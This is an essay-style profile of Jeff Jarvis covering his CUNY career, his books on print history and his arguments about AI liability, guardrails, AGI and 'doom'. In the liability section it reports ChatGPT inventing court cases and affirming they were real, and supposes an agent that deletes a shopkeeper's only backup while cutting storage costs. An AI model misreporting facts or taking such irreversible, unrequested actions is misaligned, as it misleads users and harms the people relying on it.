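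The bill never became law. The Markup's *California tried to make Google pay news outlets* (2024) reported in August that Google had made a deal instead, which included funding for AI. Jarvis took his argument to other states. In April 2025 he gave an adapted version of the paper to an Oregon Senate committee considering a similar bill. In *Testimony on Senate Bill 686* (2025), he again said that the Chamber had commissioned the paper.

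### Leaving CUNY

Jarvis announced on 6 September 2023 that he would leave CUNY at the end of the term. "Technically I'm retiring," he wrote. In April 2024 ISOJ, an annual symposium on online journalism, still listed him as the Tow professor, "soon to be emeritus", and his California paper gave his retirement date as August 2024. He probably finished his regular teaching in December 2023 and kept the title until the following summer.

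In a warm farewell post, he thanked both deans, his colleagues and a long list of donors, and wished the school "nothing but the best future". He mentioned with regret that the engagement degree was "on pause", but did not connect that with his departure. Later, apparently in early 2025, he told Plottner more bluntly that "the reason that I left is because they screwed it up at CUNY".

Both can be true, since he was still teaching there when he wrote the farewell, and a public thank-you to donors is a poor place to air a dispute. But he didn't tell Plottner what the school had done wrong, so the charge is hard to assess. In its history of the center, the school lists the degree among the achievements of 2015 to 2024 and gives no reason for the pause.

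The pause has ended, as Newmark J-School was offering scholarships to engagement applicants with a January 2026 deadline. The course description in Newmark J-School's *Engagement Journalism* includes "audience-centered storytelling", product design and data analysis. Jarvis told Plottner that he dislikes the word "audience" because he finds it too passive, and "product" because it sounds finished. One of the groups that started at his Tow-Knight Center is called the News Product Alliance. The center says it turned to AI in 2025 and now has Gina Chua, a former Reuters editor, as executive director.

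Carrie Brown, who had directed the engagement degree from the start, moved to Montclair State University in New Jersey, where Jarvis says she is rebuilding something just as exciting. Jarvis is a fellow at Montclair's Center for Cooperative Media, which he helped start while at CUNY. He is also a visiting professor at Stony Brook University, on Long Island, where he works on how new technologies, including AI, affect the way people understand and communicate. He likes that Stony Brook teaches journalism and communication in one school. He told Plottner that most journalism schools teach skills, and he thinks they also need scholars who can explain what is happening to media as a whole.

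### Gutenberg and the censor

His own books moved in that direction. *Geeks Bearing Gifts* (2014), published by CUNY's own press, still advised the news business on new relationships with the public, new forms of news and new ways to pay for it. In *Gutenberg the Geek*, an earlier short e-book, he cast the printer Johannes Gutenberg as a technology entrepreneur who had to raise capital and manage risk. By *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), after about ten years of reading, he had come to see Gutenberg as a man of the previous age who only wanted to automate the work of scribes.

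The title of Jarvis's book *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* comes from scholars in Denmark, who proposed that the age of print was an interval between two more conversational ages. Before print, news and stories changed as people passed them on. Print fixed them in copies with a beginning and an end, and eventually they came to have owners. On the internet, people can again answer, copy and alter what they read. Jarvis thinks the idea of "content" belongs to the age of print, because content is whatever fills a book or a magazine.

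Jarvis emphasizes how slowly print developed. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he said that Gutenberg was printing his Bible by about 1454 and that for fifty years printed books mostly imitated manuscripts. Page numbers and title pages spread around 1500. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper came about a century later, copyright in 1710, and steam presses only after 1800. The commercial web browser was about thirty years old when he spoke, so he reckoned that the internet was where print had been in 1480, and that nobody could yet know what it was.

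The dates are a useful warning against confident forecasts, but the comparison depends on the two technologies developing at roughly the same speed. Newspapers appeared a century and a half after printing began, whereas blogs, including Jarvis's own, appeared within about ten years of the web's start.

The story Jarvis tells most often from the book is about Niccolò Perotti, an Italian scholar. In 1470 Perotti was so offended by a shoddy printed version of the Roman writer Pliny that he wanted the Pope to appoint a learned person to check every page of type before it went to press. Historians call this the first demand for censorship of the press, but Jarvis argues that Perotti wanted somebody to catch mistakes and keep up standards, a job that editors and publishers took on over the following centuries. Jarvis calls the Pliny a translation, but it was an edition of the Latin text. This helps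 his reading, since Perotti was complaining about careless editing.

But an author rejected by one editor can try another publisher, while a censor acting for the Pope could stop a book at every press in the Pope's territory. The Church later created an Index of Forbidden Books, as Jarvis acknowledges, so Perotti's proposal anticipated censorship as well as editing.

Jarvis concludes from the episode that societies do better by building institutions that find and support good work than by chasing bad work. After the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016, he raised a lot of money for projects on disinformation, and he now thinks it was a mistake to concentrate only on "the bad stuff". He doesn't say what the new institutions should look like. He thinks editing and publishing can't cope with the amount of speech online, and that for now people must rely on the speaker's reputation, as they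 did before print. At the start of the pandemic he made a Twitter list of 600 experts on COVID, but he chose them by their credentials and where they came from, so he still relied on older institutions in deciding whom to trust.

Robin Pomeroy, who interviewed Jarvis for the World Economic Forum, called the book wonderful but didn't accept all of it. He suggested that social media feeds people views they already hold. Jarvis replied that research contradicts this, citing Axel Bruns, who reviewed the evidence on "filter bubbles" and found little sign of them, and the Danish political psychologist Michael Bang Petersen, who argues that people live in bubbles offline and that the internet exposes them to people they dislike. This answers the claim that the internet isolates people but leaves open whether contact with opponents makes them angrier. Jarvis acknowledges that the internet gives people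 plenty of material for attacking each other.

He also suggested that Black Lives Matter might be the start of a new Reformation and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 its Counter-Reformation. This is his weakest use of the history, because almost any movement and the backlash against it would fit the same pattern.

### *Magazine* and *Hot Type*

*Magazine* (2023) is a small book in a series about everyday objects. Jarvis uses the launch of Entertainment Weekly to explain how magazines made money, and he argues against the belief that journalism would be fine if everyone put up a paywall. Publishers must spend money to win each subscriber. A publisher that spends $60 on marketing to gain a reader paying $50 a year, for example, loses money unless that reader renews.

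The rest of the book is a history of what magazines were for. The Tatler and The Spectator gave people in London's coffeehouses something to talk about in the early eighteenth century. Harper's, in 1850, selected the best from a flood of new printing. Time, in the 1920s, condensed the week's news for busy readers, which Jarvis considers somewhat condescending. He thinks magazines should have become places where people with a common interest could gather. The gloss on magazine paper comes from kaolin, a slightly radioactive clay, so he says that magazines have a half-life. Plottner praised the book's humour and reporting, though he was interviewing the author and had loved Entertainment Weekly.

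*Hot Type* (2026), Jarvis's seventh book, not counting the Gutenberg e-book, is about the Linotype, a typesetting machine that newspapers began using in 1886. Until then, compositors picked metal letters out of a case one at a time. A Linotype operator typed at a keyboard, and the machine lined up a brass mould for each letter, then cast the whole line at once from molten metal. The subtitle refers to a "Magnificent Machine that Gave Birth to Mass Media and Drove Mark Twain Mad". Twain lost a fortune investing in a rival typesetting machine.

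Faster typesetting made bigger papers practical, but "gave birth to" is a strong claim for one machine. In his own timeline, Jarvis lists it beside steam presses, cheap wood-pulp paper, and stereotyping, which let printers cast copies of a whole page. He told the World Economic Forum that the average American daily sold only 4,000 copies before this industrialisation, and that scale ended the conversational side of print. Yet he keeps on his desk a directory showing that New York City had 46 daily newspapers in 1900, well after the Linotype arrived, and he told Plottner that radio and television eliminated so many of those choices. Both accounts can be true if machines first made each newspaper larger and broadcasting later left fewer of them. In that case, the Linotype helped create the mass audience, but the single paper that claimed to speak for a whole city came later and had other causes.

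## Commentary and podcasts on AI, 2023 to 2026

*The Gutenberg Parenthesis* came out in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT, and Jarvis soon began applying the book's history of print to AI. He already cohosted the weekly technology podcast *This Week in Google*, which became *Intelligent Machines* in 2025 and which he presents with Leo Laporte and Paris Martineau. By January 2024 he was also cohosting *AI Inside* with Jason Howell, and his Google profile lists a third podcast, *Breaking the News*.

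His next book, *The Web We Weave* (2024), defends the open internet against "moguls, misanthropes, and moral panic". Jarvis asks technologists, scholars, media, users and governments to make promises to one another about the future of the internet and, by extension, AI. Governments, for example, would protect free speech and assembly online and restrict them only on rational proof of harm. This standard is a sensible check on laws written in alarm, and it suits harms that build up slowly and that a later law can repair. It does not suit the risk that AI could kill everybody, because proof would come too late for a government to act on it.

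In March 2026 Bloomsbury Academic announced Intelligence: AI and Humanity, a book series edited by Jarvis. It will publish three to five non-technical books a year on what AI means for society. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the organisation Humane Intelligence, will ask what intelligence is. Charlton McIlwain of New York University will examine whether Black Americans could use AI to overcome years of white technological oppression. Matthew Kirschenbaum of the University of Virginia will warn of a "Textpocalypse", in which machine-made writing permanently changes people's relationship with text. Jarvis is less worried than Kirschenbaum. He has said he welcomes AI making "content" cheap, because journalists might then see their work as a service.

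### The Senate hearing

On 10 January 2024 Jarvis testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and journalism. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) lists the other witnesses as Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, Curtis LeGeyt of the National Association of Broadcasters, and Roger Lynch, chief executive of Condé Nast. Condé Nast belongs to Jarvis's old employer, Advance. In *In the echo chamber* (2024), a blog post about the hearing, Jarvis wrote that he went in knowing he would be "the odd man out".

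*Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024) came shortly after The New York Times sued OpenAI for training its models on Times articles. Jarvis thinks such training is "fair use", which American law allows without permission, especially when the copier turns the material into something new. He pointed out that the first federal copyright law, in 1790, left out newspapers, and that from 1792 newspapers could mail each other copies for free so that editors could reprint one another. When radio arrived, publishers threatened to stop printing programme listings, and in 1933 they forced broadcasters to keep to two news bulletins a day. Jarvis sees AI as the latest newcomer that publishers want to keep out, and asked whether it should have the same right to read and learn that journalists have.

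He later admitted that this was a metaphor, and wrote that arguing for Google's or Meta's right to read and learn "would have opened up a whole can of PR worms". But those companies are the ones that would benefit. A reporter who reads a rival's story gets one story from it, while an AI company can copy millions of articles and sell answers to people who might have read them.

*Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2024) concentrates on that last point, arguing that AI products compete with the publications that supplied their text by giving people summaries, excerpts and sometimes whole articles. Coffey said that news revenue had fallen 56 percent since 2014 while traffic to the top 46 news sites had risen 43 percent. The publishers wanted licences and a record of what each company had trained on. Lynch also disputed that training was fair use, according to The Decoder's *AI in journalism*.

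The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Jarvis thinks a model should be free to learn that "White" often comes before "House", but he accepts that it is fair to debate how companies acquire text and whether their products should quote paywalled articles. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup made a similar distinction in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, ruling that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Jarvis had told the senators he was "delighted" to find his own books in Books3, a training collection made from pirated copies, because he writes to spread ideas as well as to make money, though a writer without a professor's salary might feel differently.

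Jarvis also said that publishers who object can already opt out by posting a file that asks automated readers to stay away. Coffey had argued earlier that when a search engine mixes AI answers with its ordinary results, a publisher that opts out of the AI answers may have to give up appearing in the ordinary results too. Jarvis's own evidence suggests that publishers who depend heavily on links cannot realistically refuse. He told the senators that when Meta took down links to news in Canada, Facebook lost no traffic, while publishers lost up to a third of theirs.

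TIME's *Experts Warn Congress of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024) opened with experts calling AI a grave threat, a view Jarvis did not share, though he called it irresponsible to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where facts matter. He suggested that residents could record 100 school-board meetings, have AI transcribe them, and ask it how many boards were discussing book bans. That is a good use for a local paper, though somebody would have to check the count because facts matter there too.

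"I think AI's amazing," Jarvis wrote in *Technology Does Not Belong to the Technologists* (2026), and he relies on it every day for translation and maps. His criticism is mostly of the people who run AI companies, and it rests on five claims.

### 1. Harm comes from what people do with AI

In 2023 Jarvis went to a New York court to watch a judge question Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who had asked ChatGPT for precedents in a case about an airline snack cart and an injured knee. ChatGPT supplied cases that did not exist and, when Schwartz asked, answered that they were real. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000. In *Gibberish from the machine* (2023), an essay for the German magazine Stern, Jarvis blamed the lawyers for ignoring warnings and failing to look the cases up. Their lawyer complained that the technology had lied, but Jarvis replied that a program that predicts words has no conception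 of truth and so can't lie.

He finds the same lesson in the history of print. Authorities first burned and beheaded printers for what they printed, then went after booksellers, and finally held authors responsible. When senators proposed excluding AI from Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, Jarvis said that making an AI company liable for everything people do with its model would be like blaming the printing press. Coffey disagreed, arguing that Congress wrote the law for companies that host other people's material and that AI systems generate their own.

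The history of print supports Coffey's position more than Jarvis allows. Authors became responsible for printed works because they chose the words. Schwartz chose to file the brief, but he did not make up the cases in it. Still, a lawyer can reasonably be expected to read what a chatbot gives him before he files it.

That expectation is harder to apply to AI agents, programs that work towards a goal through many steps without waiting for approval. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to reduce the bill for online storage, and overnight it deletes the only backup of the customer records. The shopkeeper did not ask for the deletion and had no chance to check it first, whereas a printing press prints only what someone has written. The shopkeeper may be at fault for giving the agent so much access, and the developer for building one that deletes files without asking.

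Jarvis thinks responsibility "generally lies with the user", but he discusses a possible exception. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, got invented citations from Google's chatbot Bard, which Google had put next to its search engine. Jarvis accepts that Google might be responsible if this placement misled Cohen into treating Bard as search. If a company can be liable for where it puts a chatbot, then how it designs an agent should count as well.

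### 2. No guardrail can foresee every misuse

Jarvis argued in *Demote the doomsters* (2024) that the search for foolproof AI guardrails is futile because "there are too many fools among us". AI is a general machine, he wrote, and nobody can predict every bad use of a machine "that can be asked to do anything". Similarly, Gutenberg could not design movable type that would prevent people from printing propaganda or encouraging witch hunts.

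Jarvis is right about Gutenberg, but an AI company can train a model to refuse some requests, which a press maker could not do with a press. Jarvis saw an example at the Senate hearing, where a senator from Tennessee complained that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. The restriction may have been silly, but Jarvis confirmed that she was right about it.

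Imperfect guardrails can also be worth having. Say guardrails stop 950 of 1,000 people who try to misuse a model. The other 50 hardly matter if they wanted to write spam, but 50 is far too many if they wanted help making a contagious virus. In the virus case, Jarvis's premise that no guardrail will hold is a reason not to release a model with that ability, or not to build it, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. People who want to halt AI development make a similar argument.

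Jarvis would rather spread responsibility to users. He objects that strict liability for developers favours rich companies, which can afford the insurance. That is a real danger for small developers and for people who share their models freely. A law could avoid much of that danger by applying only to the most powerful models, which only rich organisations can afford to train.

### 3. Artificial general intelligence is a false goal

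Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Jarvis calls it "BS for short". In *Rethinking intelligence* (2026) he recommends a paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who now has his own company, AMI Labs. They argue that human intelligence isn't general either, since everyone is good at some things and hopeless at others. They say a system with limited energy will do better by learning a limited set of tasks than by spreading that energy over infinitely many, so the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also be the one that folds clothes.

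Building AGI doesn't require training a system on infinitely many tasks. Most kinds of mental work would fit on a long but finite list, and the skills on it overlap. A model that has learned to write code can use that skill in chemistry or accounting. And if one machine can do the jobs of many different specialists, it doesn't matter much whether any single person is general.

LeCun and his colleagues may still be right about energy. If a general model learned to work on proteins as well as a specialised one, it might use far more power, and a laboratory with a tight budget would sensibly choose the specialised one. That would make AGI a wasteful way to study proteins, but Jarvis makes the stronger claim that the whole idea is BS.

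Jarvis compares AI to the printing press on the grounds that both are general machines. This is consistent with his claim about AGI if he means that people can put AI to any use, and denies only that it will be better than people at everything. But this distinction becomes a weaker defense of his claim as a single model does more jobs well.

He also thinks company leaders exaggerate. When Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI would dwarf what people could do with steam engines or electricity, Jarvis called it "the hubris of the present tense". He added that Gutenberg did not foresee the Reformation and could not have controlled it. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more scholarly version of this view. It compares AI with electricity and computers and rejects "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence. It presents this position as a worldview and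 does not try to answer opponents point by point. Gutenberg's poor foresight is an equally good reason to distrust Altman's forecast and the forecast that AI will turn out to be ordinary.

### 4. Talk of doom serves AI companies and hides present harms

Jarvis sees the warnings of AI doom as a sales pitch. In his parody, an AI executive boasts of building a machine that will destroy worlds, then asks for investment and a role in writing the laws. Others had made the argument before him. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who wrote that doomsaying was everywhere and that this was exactly how OpenAI wanted it. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, also holds that the industry imposed the story.

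After the November 2026 midterm elections, a Politico headline credited "AI doomers" with a victory over the AI companies. The headline annoyed Jarvis, and he wrote *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026) in response. He argued that the real doomers are the people who claim that their own technology could doom humanity and that they should therefore have unfettered control of it.

That definition doesn't fit the man he calls doom's "primary prophet". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, wants nobody to build superhuman AI, including the companies. Jarvis wrongly reports him as saying that all AI should stop until humanity is ready, or else people should destroy it with thermonuclear weapons. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments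 should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban, but he didn't propose starting one. He also said he might make an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, the kind of specialised system that Jarvis and LeCun prefer.

A commercial motive doesn't easily explain a demand to shut the industry down, or the warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years working there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, writes that some people called it one anyway, which she took as a sign of how little the public trusts the industry. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears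 for the press and express them in private. If they were using fear to sell AI, they would do the reverse. Coxon is only one witness, and a company may still profit from fears its staff sincerely hold. Jarvis's explanation works better for a chief executive who warns of extinction while raising money than for people who leave AI companies or never worked for one.

In *Demote the doomsters*, Jarvis attacked a paper in Science, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, for neglecting present harms. He accused them of glossing over bias, fraud, environmental damage and the treatment of workers who clean training data, in order "to cry doom". He is partly right. Bengio and colleagues do name social injustice, crime, mass manipulation and surveillance, but mainly as things that more capable AI would make worse, and they say little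 about the data workers. Their subject, however, was extreme risk. Jarvis also complained that they expect technology to solve the problems it creates. Yet much of the paper is about government, and it calls for powers to license the most capable systems and halt their development.

Someone can share Jarvis's priorities without accepting his theory of motives. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that extreme risks are possible but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources.

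Jarvis gives journalists part of the blame. In the Stern essay, he argued that they see AI as competition and have therefore fallen into another moral panic, as they did over comic books and video games. On disinformation, he cited a 2020 study in which no American age group spent more than a minute a day on average with fake news. The figure is useful context for more alarming headlines, but an average of a minute could mean that everyone spent a minute, or that one person in a hundred spent 100 minutes and the rest spent none. The second pattern is more worrying.

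### 5. TESCREAL beliefs drive the talk of doom

TESCREAL is an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Jarvis devotes much of the glossary to these beliefs. He says AI leaders want to merge people with machines, settle the universe and fill it with enormous numbers of future beings, whose happiness outweighs the troubles of people alive now. He says that by "doom" they mean losing that future.

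In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) makes the case with more inside knowledge, having belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019. Torres thinks journalists keep interviewing its members without knowing where their worldview came from or how it helped start the race for superintelligence. That history is real, and Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get early funding.

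Critics of the acronym object that it lumps unlike groups together. Torres's own examples of people in the movement include Soares, who wants to stop superintelligence, while Jarvis's glossary puts Elon Musk, who is building robots and brain implants, among the same "cultists". People who agree about the distant future can want opposite AI policies in the near term. Effective altruists also differ among themselves. Jarvis writes that they threw out mosquito nets in favour of superintelligent AI. Some did move their money that way, but GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement, has continued to recommend nets.

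Jarvis is least fair to Dario Amodei, a cofounder of Anthropic. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell, Amodei considered whether to give $10,000 to a charity that fights tuberculosis or to one that helps vaccinate African children. He preferred the tuberculosis charity, partly because he thought an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's". Jarvis calls this kind of thinking a bridge to eugenics. Many people will dislike Amodei's calculation, but he was comparing ages to choose between two charities that help the poor, whereas eugenicists rank people by heredity and try to control who has children.

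Fear of extinction also does not depend on longtermism. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, without counting anyone born later. To rebut this argument, Jarvis would have to show that the chance is far below 1 percent, and the origins of the idea are not evidence for or against that.
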